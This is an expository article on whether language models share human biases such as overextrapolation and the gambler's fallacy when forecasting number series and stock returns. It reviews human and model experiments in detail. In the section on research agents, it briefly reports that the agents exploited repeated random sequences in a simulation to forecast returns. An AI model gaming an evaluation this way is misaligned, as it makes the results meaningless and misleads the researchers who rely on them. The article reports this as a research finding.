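# Do language models inherit human biases about trends when forecasting sequences?

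## Human beliefs about trends and how a language model makes a forecast

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. It can process numbers as well as words, so anyone can paste in a list of monthly sales, share returns or coin flips and ask for the next entry. Decades of experiments in psychology and economics show that people doing this task extend recent trends too far into the future and find patterns in pure chance. The models learned largely from human writing, and economists have begun to check whether their forecasts contain the same errors. The answer matters to anyone who relies on a model's forecasts. It also matters to researchers who would like models to answer surveys in place of people, because they would want the models to make the same errors people do.

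### Three beliefs about a streak

Suppose a fund has gained 2 percent in each of the last five months. Someone who extrapolates expects the trend to continue and forecasts another gain of 1 or 2 percent. Someone who commits the gambler's fallacy thinks a loss is due because good luck must be balanced by bad. Someone who believes in the hot hand thinks the fund's manager is in good form and puts the chance of a sixth gain above its usual level.

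After five good months, extrapolation and hot-hand belief both lead people to expect another, and people often confuse the two. Extrapolation relies on the size of past movements and needs no theory of what caused them. Hot-hand belief is about the source of the results. If a new manager takes over after the fifth month, someone who believed the old manager had a hot hand loses the reason for optimism, but someone extrapolating from the same five numbers does not.

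The gambler's fallacy also depends on how people picture the source of a sequence. Rabin (2000), in *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers*, recounts an experiment in which Gold and Hester told students that a coin painted red and black had just landed red four times in a row. Each student could take 70 points for certain or gamble for 100 on a colour that the experimenters had assigned. The certain points were chosen by 24 of the 29 students assigned red but only 8 of the 30 assigned black, so the students evidently thought black was due. When another group had to wait 24 minutes before the next flip, the gap shrank to 18 of 32 against 13 of 29, as though they thought the delay made black less due.

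### When a streak is informative

Each of these expectations is correct for some process. Suppose a coin lands heads five times in a row. If the forecaster knows that the coin is fair, the chance of a sixth head is still 1/2. If she knows nothing about the coin, suppose she starts with a uniform prior, which treats every probability of heads p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of five heads is p⁵, which averages 1/6 over all values of p, and the probability of six heads is p⁶, which averages 1/7. The chance of a sixth head after five is the ratio of these averages, 6/7.

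Real coins are much closer to fair. A forecaster who is 99 percent sure that the coin is fair, and keeps 1 percent for a coin of unknown bias, should put the chance of a sixth head in a row at about 52 percent. A reversal really is more likely with a shuffled deck of cards, and the gambler's fallacy amounts to reasoning about a coin in the same way. After five red cards, 21 of the remaining 47 cards are red, so the chance of another red falls to 45 percent.

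There is better evidence for the hot hand, the tendency of a player to keep scoring after a run of hits, than researchers first found. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky (1985) looked at how often basketball players scored after a run of hits, found no momentum, and concluded that fans and coaches were seeing an illusion. In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) identified a flaw in the method, which also appears with a fair coin. When the coin is flipped three times, six of the eight possible sequences contain at least one flip that comes straight after a head. The share of heads among those flips, calculated for each sequence and then averaged over the six, is 5/12 rather than 1/2. The shortfall grows with the length of the streak, and in 100 flips the share of heads after five heads in a row averages about 0.35. A player with no hot hand should therefore seem to shoot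 worse after a streak. Once Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this, the 1985 data showed substantial streak shooting, though they add that believers may still overrate the effect.

Rabin points out that if a coin is fair, guessing tails after five heads is not a mistake, since either guess wins half the time. The error appears only when someone states a probability or accepts a bet at unequal odds, so the points in Gold and Hester's experiment are better evidence than a tally of guesses.

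Outside the laboratory, nobody tells people what process generated a sequence, so they infer it from how the sequence looks. The Psychonomic Society's *Waking sleeping numbers with your hot hand* describes experiments in which Fischer and Savranevski asked participants to explain 36 binary sequences. Almost all of the nearly 1,000 explanations fell into four groups: chance devices, human performance, personal traits, and periodic processes such as the weather. The alternation rate, the share of neighbouring outcomes that differ, largely predicted which explanation people chose. People were more likely to attribute a sequence to chance the more it alternated, although a fair coin alternates only half the time.

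People who aren't told how a sequence is generated can lean toward expecting streaks to continue, even with coin tosses. In *Gestalt approach and cognitive fallacies* (2025), 133 students predicted tosses without being told whether the coin was fair. In one task, 65 mostly bet on streaks continuing, 32 mostly bet on reversals, and 36 split evenly. Each student was classified from eight predictions, and someone guessing at random would split evenly about 27 percent of the time, the same share as in the experiment. The classifications are therefore weak evidence about individuals, but chance is a less likely explanation for the group's two-to-one lean toward continuation.

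### Rabin's urn

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a head makes tails more likely on the next flip of a fair coin. It is usually explained by the law of small numbers, the name that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave in 1971 to the belief that even a small sample should closely resemble the population it came from. Rabin modeled this belief with a forecaster who thinks that coin flips work like draws from an urn without replacement. If the urn holds five balls marked heads and five marked tails, drawing a head leaves four heads and five tails, so the forecaster puts the chance of tails on the next flip at 5/9. The fallacy weakens as the urn grows. With N balls, half of them heads, the forecaster puts the chance of a second head at (N/2 − 1)/(N − 1), which is 1/3 for four balls, 4/9 for ten, and almost exactly 1/2 for a thousand.

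*The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies* (Rabin and Vayanos, 2010) uses sequences that participants in an older experiment invented to look like coin flips. On average, participants wrote another head about 40 percent of the time after one head, and 30 percent of the time after three heads. The 40 percent figure is what they would get by drawing without replacement from an urn of six balls, three for heads and three for tails. About 15 percent of the participants instead repeated the same outcome too often.

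Taken literally, the ten-ball urn makes a sixth head impossible after five. Rabin avoids this by assuming the forecaster believes that someone refills the urn after every second draw, an assumption he admits is artificial.

The same mistaken model produces the opposite forecast when the person does not know what the urn contains. Rabin's example is a financial analyst who is equally likely to be bad, average or good, with a success rate of 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. If the analyst succeeds two years running, the correct probability that she is good is 64 percent. Under the mistaken model, each type of analyst draws without replacement from an urn of four balls. The bad analyst's urn contains only one success, so she cannot succeed twice. The average analyst succeeds twice with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and the good one with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. Someone using this model therefore puts the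 chance that she is good at 75 percent, because they underestimate how often luck produces streaks and give talent too much credit.

The expectation of a reversal is therefore stronger early in a run, but the inflated belief in talent outweighs it later. Rabin gives an example in which one analyst in seven always succeeds, one in seven always fails and the rest succeed half the time. His biased observer imagines each analyst's results being drawn from a four-ball urn and, after seeing a few results from each of many analysts, also overestimates how many always succeed or always fail.

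| Successes so far | Biased observer's chance of another | Correct chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 64.3% |
| 2 | 80.3% | 72.2% |
| 3 | 83.6% | 80.8% |

Part of the jump after two successes is an artefact, because the urn has just been refilled and the observer does not expect a reversal. After three successes the observer expects a reversal again but still overshoots.

Rabin and Vayanos get the same pattern without the refilling. In their model, a fund's return is the sum of the managers' ability, which changes slowly, and luck, which the observer wrongly expects to reverse. After a good month, the observer expects worse luck, which lowers the next forecast, but also thinks more highly of the managers' ability, which raises it. The luck effect fades sooner, so after a long enough run of good months the observer expects another. This happens only if the observer is unsure what produces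 the results. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair learns nothing about the coin from a streak and keeps predicting reversals.

Researchers disagree about the urn model. Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, favour an explanation built on Rabin's version, while Noor and Payró (2026), in *Belief in Mean Reversion and the Law of Small Numbers*, describe people as believing that a coin's bias corrects itself. Dorst, in *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, argues that expecting a reversal need not be irrational. A careful reasoner may be unsure whether a process tends to switch, to repeat or to do neither. If her evidence makes switching more probable than repeating, she will forecast a reversal when she averages over her hypotheses. This argument is reasonable for share prices or a queue of cars, but it seems too generous for coins, since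 most people have good reason to think that flips are independent.

### Series with a persistence

Coin flips have two outcomes. For sales or returns, researchers mostly use the first-order autoregressive process, in which each value depends on the one before:

x(t+1) = μ + ρx(t) + noise

Here μ is a constant, the noise is random with an average of zero, and ρ is the persistence, the share of a deviation from the average that carries over to the next period. When ρ = 0, the series is pure noise around μ, and past values don't help forecast the next one. When ρ = 1 and μ = 0, the series is a random walk, and the best forecast is the latest value. When ρ is between 0 and 1, the series drifts back toward its long-run average of μ/(1 − ρ).

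This process is useful because it has an exact rational benchmark, μ + ρx(t). Suppose the average is 0 and the latest value is 10. The best forecast is 0 if ρ = 0, 5 if ρ = 0.5 and 10 if ρ = 1. A person who forecasts 8 is acting as if ρ were 0.8, and researchers call this implied value the perceived persistence, ρ̂. If the true ρ is 0.5, the person has overextrapolated by a measurable amount. This process cannot justify a forecast of 12 after values of 8 and 10, because without drift, even a random walk gives no reason to expect a further rise.

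It also matters whether a streak is in the values or in their changes. When ρ = 0, five rises in a row usually leave the latest value well above average, so a fall is the best forecast and expecting one is not the gambler's fallacy.

### How a model turns numbers into a forecast

A language model uses the same basic procedure to forecast a sequence as to generate any other text. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Depending on the model, 104.7 might become "104", "." and "7", or five separate characters. The model then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The leading digits of a numerical forecast are therefore fixed before the later ones are generated.

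Picking a token at random according to the probabilities is called sampling, and the temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, if a model gives "up" 60 percent and "down" 40 percent, it answers "up" in six runs out of ten at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the probability of "up" rises to 69 percent, and as the temperature approaches zero it approaches 100 percent. A researcher may therefore get different results from a single low-temperature reply, from the average of a hundred samples, and from the token probabilities themselves. The probability a model states when asked directly can also differ from how often it chooses each answer. A model can write that the chance of tails is 50 percent and still choose "tails" far more often than "heads" when the prompt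 asks for a guess.

The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's billions of parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, point out that this text includes financial journalism, analysts' reports, transcripts of earnings calls and investment forums, where writers habitually write as if recent performance will last. A model gets better at predicting such text by reproducing the habit. But the text also includes statistics textbooks that explain the gambler's fallacy, and it is far from obvious in advance which kind of text will influence the forecast when the model is given only a list of returns.

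Post-training, which Gao and colleagues call alignment, turns the pretrained model into an assistant using example answers and people's ratings of the model's replies. Gao and colleagues suspect that raters who believe in trends may strengthen the bias at this stage.

A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, and many current models do so by default. The model then bases its answer partly on that reasoning, so a sentence such as "this looks like random noise" can change the forecast. A model with the right tools can write and run a program that estimates ρ from the data. The forecast then depends mainly on the method the model chose, and much less on the number it would have predicted without the calculation.

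### What it would take to inherit a bias

A language model and people might both overextrapolate for unrelated reasons, so a resemblance between their errors does not establish inheritance. Evidence for inheritance should show that the model errs in the same direction as people, measured against a benchmark that fits the process, and that its error varies with conditions as theirs does. Human forecasters overreact most to series with no persistence and least to random walks. They also expect reversals from a coin they trust to be fair and continuation from one they doubt. A model that added a fixed 10 percent to every trend would not reproduce this variation, even if its average error matched the human average.

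The remaining requirement, that the model got its bias from people through the text or the raters, is the hardest to establish. A program trained to continue sequences might favour continuation even if no human author had ever chased a trend. Gao and colleagues infer the source of the bias from what the training text contains and who does the rating. Their experiments measured the model's forecasts before and after further training, but did not vary the original text or the raters.

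## Forecasting artificial number series with known persistence

Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues measured how much people overextrapolate autoregressive series in *Overreaction in Expectations* (2021; final version in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2023). Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with language models.

### How people forecast a simulated series

The 207 participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each received a first-order autoregressive series with a persistence ρ of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, assigned at random. The constant μ was zero, and the random shocks had a standard deviation of 20. Participants saw a chart of 40 past values and read that the series was a "stable random process". They forecast the next two values, saw the next one appear on the chart, and forecast again, for 40 rounds. More accurate forecasts earned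 more money, and a forecast that was off by 20 or more earned nothing.

A single forecast is enough to calculate someone's perceived persistence, ρ̂, but that forecast could be arbitrary. Afrouzi and colleagues therefore plotted all the one-step forecasts at each level of ρ against the latest values and took the slope of the best-fitting line as the group's perceived persistence.

| True ρ | People's ρ̂ | Best forecast after a value of 20 | Forecast implied by people's ρ̂ |
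|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 4 | 12.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 8 | 15.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 12 | 17.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 16 | 18.2 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 20 | 19.8 |

People noticed that some series were more persistent than others, but they adjusted only about half as much as they should have. The error is therefore largest for pure noise and disappears for a random walk. A simple habit of following trends does not explain the table, because a person who applied one fixed rule to every series would have the same ρ̂ in every row.

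Ignorance of statistics doesn't explain the bias either. Afrouzi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 204 MIT students of electrical engineering and computer science, and told half of them that the series was a first-order autoregressive process with a fixed ρ between 0 and 1. Both halves showed about the same bias. A simple regression on the values already shown would have come close to the best forecasts, so the benchmark was not too demanding.

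Perceived persistence summarises the forecasts but doesn't explain them. People overreacted more at longer horizons, whereas if they only had the wrong ρ in mind, the error would fade as they looked further ahead. With a ρ̂ of 0.62, the forecast for five steps after a value of 20 would be only 1.8. Afrouzi and colleagues argue that people use the latest value to judge the long-run average of the series because it comes to mind most easily. They tested this by drawing a red line at zero on the chart in one version and, in another, making participants click on the value from ten rounds earlier before each forecast. Both changes reduced the overreaction.

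### Language models reading charts

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave the task to six language models released in 2023 and 2024. They classed GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro as large models, and GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash as smaller ones. For each of the six levels of ρ, they simulated 100 series with the same shock size as in the human experiment. The models received each series as an image of a chart and made five rounds of forecasts. Every request included the whole conversation so far, so a model had access to its earlier forecasts, as a person would.

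In one-step forecasts, the large models' perceived persistence (ρ̂) was close to the true ρ at every level. The smaller models' ρ̂ was too high, and the gap was widest at low ρ, as it is for people. The large models are unlikely to have done well by accident, because a model that could not read the chart and always answered with a number near zero would have looked right at ρ = 0 but badly wrong at ρ = 1.

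The large models were less accurate in two variations on the task. One was forecasting five steps ahead, where their ρ̂ was too high, again mostly at low ρ. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because Bini and colleagues calculate ρ̂ as the fifth root of the slope of the forecasts. Suppose a model forecasts 1 after a value of 20, when the best forecast is almost 0. That error is trivial beside shocks of 20, but the slope is 0.05 and its fifth root is 0.55.

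The other variation was to tell the models that the series was an autoregressive process with a fixed ρ between 0 and 1. This pushed ρ̂ too high even one step ahead, although the same information had made no difference to the MIT students. Bini and colleagues think that extra information can interfere with a model's forecasts. Another possibility is that naming the process suggests persistence. The midpoint of the stated range is 0.5, which is far too high for a series of pure noise.

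It is also unclear whether size separates the two groups. The developers have not published the models' sizes, and Bini and colleagues rely on unofficial estimates for most of them and have none for GPT-4o. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, GPT-4o scored 88.7 against 86.5 for GPT-4, so the model classed as smaller was, if anything, more capable. The two Gemini models scored less than a point apart. Only the Claude pair had a wide gap, 75.2 against 86.8.

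### Ten questions about beliefs

The same paper also tested these six models and six others on ten questions from psychology experiments. Three questions covered neglect of sample size, and the rest covered neglect of base rates, the conjunction fallacy, the gambler's fallacy, confirmation bias, anchoring and two forms of overconfidence. One of the sample-size questions describes two hospitals, with about 45 and 15 births a day, and asks which had more days when over 60 percent of the babies were boys. The answer is the smaller hospital, because proportions vary more in small samples, but many people say there would be no difference.

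Bini and colleagues asked each model each question 100 times. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually gave the rational answer on all ten questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each did so on eight, and Meta's Llama 3 70B on five. Across the four model families, a rational answer was about 41 percentage points more likely from a newer model than from an older one, and about 24 points more likely from a large model than from a smaller one. On questions about preferences, such as whether to accept a risky bet, newer and larger models instead answered more like people.

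These questions are weaker evidence about forecasting than the charts are. Bini and colleagues count four of them as tests of overextrapolation, but none involves predicting the next value of a series. Several are also famous. The conjunction question is about Linda, the bank teller who may or may not be a feminist, and is almost word for word the same as in the original experiment. A larger model may have learned the published answer, but no model can have seen the continuation of a series that a researcher has just simulated.

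### Numbers in place of charts

Gao and colleagues, the economists who attributed extrapolation to financial writing, ran their version of the experiment on Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that anyone can download and modify. They kept the six levels of ρ and the shock size but replaced the chart with a list of the last 40 values. In each round, they asked the model to forecast the change in the series over each of the next two steps. They set the temperature to zero.

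They measured the error with the overreaction coefficient b, which Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, had applied to professional forecasts of the economy. The forecaster predicts each value in the series twice, first from two steps away and then from one step away, after seeing the latest value. The revision is the new forecast minus the old one, and the error is the actual value minus the new forecast. If a forecaster typically goes from 5 to 15 and the value turns out to be 10, the revision is +10, the error is −5, and b is −0.5. A negative b means that the forecaster tends to revise too far.

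Gao and colleagues found that the model as downloaded had a b of −0.456 at ρ = 0, which rose steadily to −0.260 at ρ = 1. All six values were clearly different from zero. People's b is also most negative when ρ is low, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the model reproduces the human pattern.

### What b measures

Afrouzi and colleagues had already warned that b is a poor measure of how much someone overreacts, and based their main result on perceived persistence instead. A short calculation shows why. Take a forecaster who always acts as if the persistence were ρ̂, in a series with an average of zero. The one-step forecast is ρ̂x(t), and the earlier forecast of the same value was ρ̂²x(t−1). The next value is ρx(t) plus noise, so:

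error = (ρ − ρ̂)x(t) + noise

revision = ρ̂[x(t) − ρ̂x(t−1)]

The slope b is the covariance of the error and the revision divided by the variance of the revision. If V is the variance of the series, neighbouring values have a covariance of ρV. The covariance of the error and the revision is then ρ̂(ρ − ρ̂)(1 − ρρ̂)V, and the variance of the revision is ρ̂²(1 − 2ρρ̂ + ρ̂²)V. Dividing gives, for any ρ below 1:

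b = (ρ − ρ̂)(1 − ρρ̂) / [ρ̂(1 − 2ρρ̂ + ρ̂²)]

b is negative whenever ρ̂ is above ρ, so its sign is informative, but its size is not. When ρ = 0, the series is pure noise and the formula reduces to −1/(1 + ρ̂²), so b moves closer to zero as the mistake gets larger. An almost perfect forecaster with a ρ̂ of 0.1 has a b of −0.99. The human participants' ρ̂ of 0.45 would give −0.83, and a ρ̂ of 1, which treats the noise as a random walk, gives −0.5. A perfect forecaster of noise never revises, which leaves b undefined.

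Random error in the forecasts causes a further problem, which Afrouzi and colleagues also point out. A forecaster might use exactly the right ρ but add a small random amount n to each one-step forecast. A high n raises the revision and lowers the error by the same amount, which alone makes b negative. If n has standard deviation s and the shocks to the series have standard deviation σ, then b = −s²/(ρ²σ² + s²). With σ = 20 and s = 10, b is −1 at ρ = 0, −0.41 at ρ = 0.6 and −0.20 at ρ = 1. An unbiased but erratic forecaster would therefore seem to overreact, especially when persistence is low.

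Two hypothetical forecasters provide benchmarks for the Qwen results. The first always repeats the latest value, which is pure overextrapolation, and has a b of −(1 − ρ)/2. The second knows the true ρ but imitates the series, adding a random shock that the best forecast would leave out. This is a natural mistake for a program trained to produce plausible continuations. If the second forecaster does the same for the two-step forecast, its b is −1/[2(1 + ρ²)].

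| True ρ | Qwen3-32B | Repeats the latest value | Imitates the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.40 | −0.48 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.20 | −0.37 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| 1 | −0.260 | 0 | −0.25 |

The imitator comes closer to the model's results overall, although it does not overextrapolate at all. This doesn't prove that Qwen3-32B was imitating. At a temperature of zero, the model does not draw its shocks at random, though its answers could still vary erratically from one list of numbers to the next. Perceived persistence (ρ̂) would distinguish the two forecasters, since it is always 1 for the repeater and equals the true ρ for the imitator. Gao and colleagues report b but not ρ̂.

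The model's one-step forecasts varied far too much. At ρ = 0 the best forecast is always 0, yet the model's forecasts had a standard deviation of 18.9, almost as large as that of the series itself. At ρ = 0.6 it was 24.9, when the best forecasts would have had a standard deviation of 15. These are large errors, but repeating the latest value and imitating the series would both produce them, so the variation alone doesn't show which the model was doing, if either.

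### Asking for changes

The wording of the prompt may also have contributed to the result. Gao and colleagues asked the model to forecast changes because they believe people looking at a chart start from the last value and then judge the next movement. Asking for changes makes the model's task resemble the human one, but it also supplies the anchor whose influence the experiment is meant to detect.

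Suppose a series is pure noise around 0 and its latest value is 20. A model asked for the next value can correctly answer 0 by staying near the average of the list, but a model asked for the change has to answer −20. If it answers 0 instead, perhaps because small changes seem safe, the researcher records a forecast of 20 and a ρ̂ of 1. Any tendency to predict small changes therefore counts as overreaction, and the distortion is largest at low ρ, where the correct changes are largest. The repeater in the table shows how this tendency alone would affect b.

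Always predicting no change cannot be the whole explanation. At ρ = 1 that is the best forecast and would give a b of zero, but Qwen3-32B had −0.26. Random errors with a standard deviation of about 15 in both forecasts would produce that figure. So would adding 40 percent of the latest movement to each forecast, which is real trend-chasing. Asking the same model for the next value as well as for the change would show how much the wording of the question matters.

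### Why the two studies differ

Bini and colleagues found that some models forecast almost perfectly, while Gao and colleagues found a large error at every level of persistence. Model size could explain the difference. By unofficial estimates, Claude 3 Haiku has about 20 billion parameters and Gemini 1.5 Flash about 30 billion, while the large models each have roughly a trillion. Qwen3-32B is among the smaller models, which also did badly in the chart experiment.

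But the studies also differ in how they presented the data. People can see the average and usual range of a series on a chart, while a model has to work them out from a list of numbers. The red line that helped people suggests that such details matter, at least for human forecasters. One study also asked for values and the other for changes, and they measured error differently. With so many differences, we can't tell from the results which one is responsible. The difference in error measures is the easiest to check, because it only requires calculating ρ̂ from forecasts that Gao and colleagues already have.

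Another experiment makes size a less convincing explanation. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats a study in which Kremer and colleagues (2011) asked people to forecast the next day's demand for a product. The measure is how strongly forecasts respond to the latest demand figure. The best response is 0 in a stable market and 0.94 in an unstable one, and people's responses were 0.59 and 0.89. The models also overreacted in the stable market and underreacted in the unstable one, but they reacted less than people in both. They were therefore closer to the best response than people in the stable market and further from it in the unstable one, so calling them simply more rational would be misleading. GPT-4, which forecast almost perfectly from charts, was one of the two models whose answers were closest to people's across this paper's experiments with individual decision-makers.

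### Agents that build their own forecasting models

The models in these experiments are now old, and more recent systems can analyse data before they forecast. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave simulated data to AI agents, including two called Sol and Terra, and had them submit their own forecasting models. In this simulation, one predictor, whose persistence is 0.5 or 0.95, explains at most 1 percent of the variation in next month's return, and in some conditions none. The rest of the variation is due to chance. The agents also received seven series unrelated to returns, with persistence between 0.3 and 0.99.

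This task tests a different skill from the chart experiment. The returns have almost no trend to extend, so the risk is mistaking a chance relationship for a real one. A persistent predictor makes that mistake easier, because it can seem to forecast returns in a short sample when its shocks are correlated with theirs. Half of the conditions include such a correlation. An agent that made this mistake would be finding a pattern in noise, as people do, but it could still perceive persistence correctly.

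The agents also exploited a weakness in the simulation. Where the random part of the returns came from a finite pool, sequences sometimes recurred, and some of the submitted models used these repeats to forecast the next return. Repeating the human experiment with such agents would therefore require new random shocks for every series.

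## Forecasting stock returns from past returns and charts

The best forecast for a simulated series can be calculated, but nobody knows exactly what process produces stock returns. Researchers therefore compare how forecasts depend on past returns with how later returns actually depended on them. The actual dependence is weak. A stock that did well last week or month tends to do very slightly worse in the next, so the persistence of returns is close to zero or slightly negative. People overextrapolated most from simulated series with similar persistence.

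### What investors expect

Investors expect more from shares after prices have risen. *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) compared six surveys covering 1963 to 2011, including a Gallup poll, a survey of chief financial officers and a tally of investment newsletters. The surveys largely agreed, and optimism was higher after the market had gone up. When Greenwood and Shleifer converted the Gallup answers into percentages, investors expected a return of 14.3 percent for the coming year in January 2000, shortly before the market peaked, and 3.9 percent in February 2009, just before it hit bottom. In a chart in NBER's *The Return of Survey Expectations*, the line for Gallup investors' expectations nearly overlaps the line for the past year's return on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. When investors had high expectations, they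 put money into share funds, but the returns that followed were low on average.

Some forecasters do the opposite. In *Beliefs and Stock Market Fluctuations*, Thesmar and Verner collected an independent equity research firm's forecasts from 1956 to 2024. The firm expected lower returns after high ones, and its forecasts predicted later returns. Text about the stock market therefore contains both kinds of forecast, though trend-following is more common in surveys.

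For individual stocks, the best evidence on people comes from Forcerank, a website where members of the public competed to rank ten stocks by their return, usually over the next week. Da, Huang and Jin (2018; journal version 2021), in *Extrapolative Beliefs in the Cross-Section*, found that participants ranked stocks higher after good returns and gave the latest week the most weight. They reacted more strongly to losses than to gains, and losses affected their rankings for longer. Participants who worked in finance relied less on past returns. Stocks that participants ranked high tended to do worse than stocks they ranked low. Buying the low-ranked stocks and selling the high-ranked ones would have earned almost 18 percent a year, after adjustment for standard risk factors.

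### GPT-4o in the ranking contests

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, on 1,283 of these contests from 2016 and 2017. For each contest, the model received a grid of the ten stocks' last 12 weekly returns, without company names or dates, and ranked the stocks for the following week. The human participants could also use news and anything else they knew.

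Chen and colleagues then estimated how much each past week's return contributed to a stock's rank and to its actual return in the following week. The table gives their estimates, expressed as the effect of a weekly return 10 percentage points higher.

| Week of the higher return | Places gained in people's ranking | Places gained in GPT-4o's ranking | Change in next week's actual return (points) |
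|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 1.3 | 3.9 | +0.1 |
| One week earlier | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Two weeks earlier | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Three weeks earlier | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

GPT-4o reacted to the latest week three times as strongly as people did. The +0.1 in the last column is too small to distinguish from zero, so in this sample the latest week's return did not help predict the next week's. Returns reversed only after a delay, and higher returns from five and six weeks back went with slightly higher returns the next week. GPT-4o's main mistake was therefore to rely on an uninformative return, rather than to bet against a known reversal.

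The result is even stronger when Chen and colleagues replace returns with ranks. A stock's weekly ranks over the latest 12 weeks account for 84 percent of the variation in GPT-4o's rankings, compared with 10 percent for people. Almost all of GPT-4o's 84 percent comes from the latest week, so the model in effect sorted the ten stocks by that week's returns.

Sorting by the last column is also the easiest way to answer the question. A ranking has to put the ten stocks in order even if the forecaster expects them all to return about the same, so the 3.9 places show the direction of GPT-4o's forecasts but not how large a difference it expected. The direction is still informative, because a model that expected reversals would have sorted the column the other way. GPT-4o also reported an average confidence of 73 percent in its rankings.

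GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.28 with people's because both favoured last week's winners. The correlation disappears once past ranks are taken into account, so it isn't evidence that the model had learned something particular about how people judge stocks.

Giving GPT-4o 24 weeks of returns instead of 12 reduced the effect of the latest week from 3.9 places to 3.4 and raised the effect of the week before from 0.3 to 1.0. When the prompt also included company data such as earnings and market value, the latest week's effect was about 3.7 places. The tendency held in both tests, but the sizes of the effects varied with the amount of data in the prompt.

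It is less clear that these rankings would have lost money. Chen and colleagues found that stocks GPT-4o ranked higher did slightly worse in the following week, but the difference could easily be chance for the full ranking from 12 weeks of data. The evidence of worse returns is somewhat stronger for the part of the ranking that past returns explain. One would expect these results if GPT-4o was mostly following noise.

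### Gains, losses and new labels

In the latest week, people reacted more to losses than to gains, but GPT-4o did not. A 10 percent gain raised a stock by 1.0 place in people's rankings, and a 10 percent loss lowered it by 1.7. In GPT-4o's rankings, the gain raised it by 4.1 places and the loss lowered it by 3.6. This suggests that GPT-4o had not absorbed people's beliefs about stocks in detail. It was more like people in older weeks, where losses continued to affect its rankings after most gains had stopped mattering.

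Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the same numbers but described them as quarterly changes in companies' cash flows. The effect of the latest figure barely changed, at 3.9 places. GPT-4o apparently tends to carry recent figures forward whatever they measure, not just share prices. This tendency might come from business writing in general or from the way models continue lists of numbers, and this test cannot separate the two.

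In another version, the model received ten candlestick charts instead of the grid. These show each day's opening, highest, lowest and closing price, with rising days in green and falling days in red. GPT-4o still favoured recent winners, but much less strongly. A return 10 percentage points higher in the latest week raised a stock by 0.6 places, and in the week before by 0.5. Past weekly returns explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in these rankings, compared with 35 percent for the grid, and the correlation with people's rankings was close to zero. Chen and colleagues see the charts as further evidence of extrapolation, but the evidence is weak because nearly all of the variation came from something else, perhaps other features of the charts or mistakes in reading them.

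### Forecasting the whole market

The American Association of Individual Investors asks its members every week whether they are bullish, neutral or bearish about the stock market over the next six months. For each of 438 months between July 1987 and June 2024, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the previous 12 monthly returns of the S&P 500 and asked it the same question. They scored its answers as 1, 0 or −1 and compared them with the percentage of bullish members minus the percentage of bearish ones.

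Both the survey members and GPT-4o became more bullish after good months. Their raw weights are not comparable, because GPT-4o's answer jumps between three values while the survey average moves gradually. Relative to the normal variation in each, when the latest month's return was 5 points higher, the survey average rose by about 0.4 standard deviations and GPT-4o's score by about 0.6. Survey members' reactions to a month's return faded after four months, but GPT-4o gave positive weight to all 12 months. GPT-4o was also more optimistic, with an average score of 0.37 against 0.06 for the survey.

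GPT-4o gave the latest of the 12 monthly returns more than four times the weight of the oldest, though none of the 12 had a detectable relation to the market's actual return over the next six months. A forecaster who has only these 12 returns could reasonably give each some weight, since their average is a clue to the market's long-run return, but an average weights every month equally.

Chen and colleagues asked three other models the same question: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025). The three models' answers correlated with GPT-4o's at between 0.67 and 0.74. The weight on the latest month was 8.9 for o1-preview, 9.2 for GPT-4o, 10.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini, the newest model, relied most on the latest month, although it and o1-preview both write out their reasoning before they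 answer. Bini and colleagues had found that newer models answer textbook questions about beliefs more rationally, but no such improvement is visible here.

When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain its forecasts, it mostly cited recent gains and upward momentum. Telling it to avoid human biases did not remove the pattern.

### Does GPT-4o notice persistence?

In the experiments with simulated series, people adjusted to persistence, but only about half as much as they should have. To test whether GPT-4o adjusts, Chen and colleagues replaced the real market returns with simulated ones. They generated 1,164 sets of 12 monthly returns for each of seven levels of persistence, from −0.9 to 0.9, and asked the model whether the market would go up or down over the next six months.

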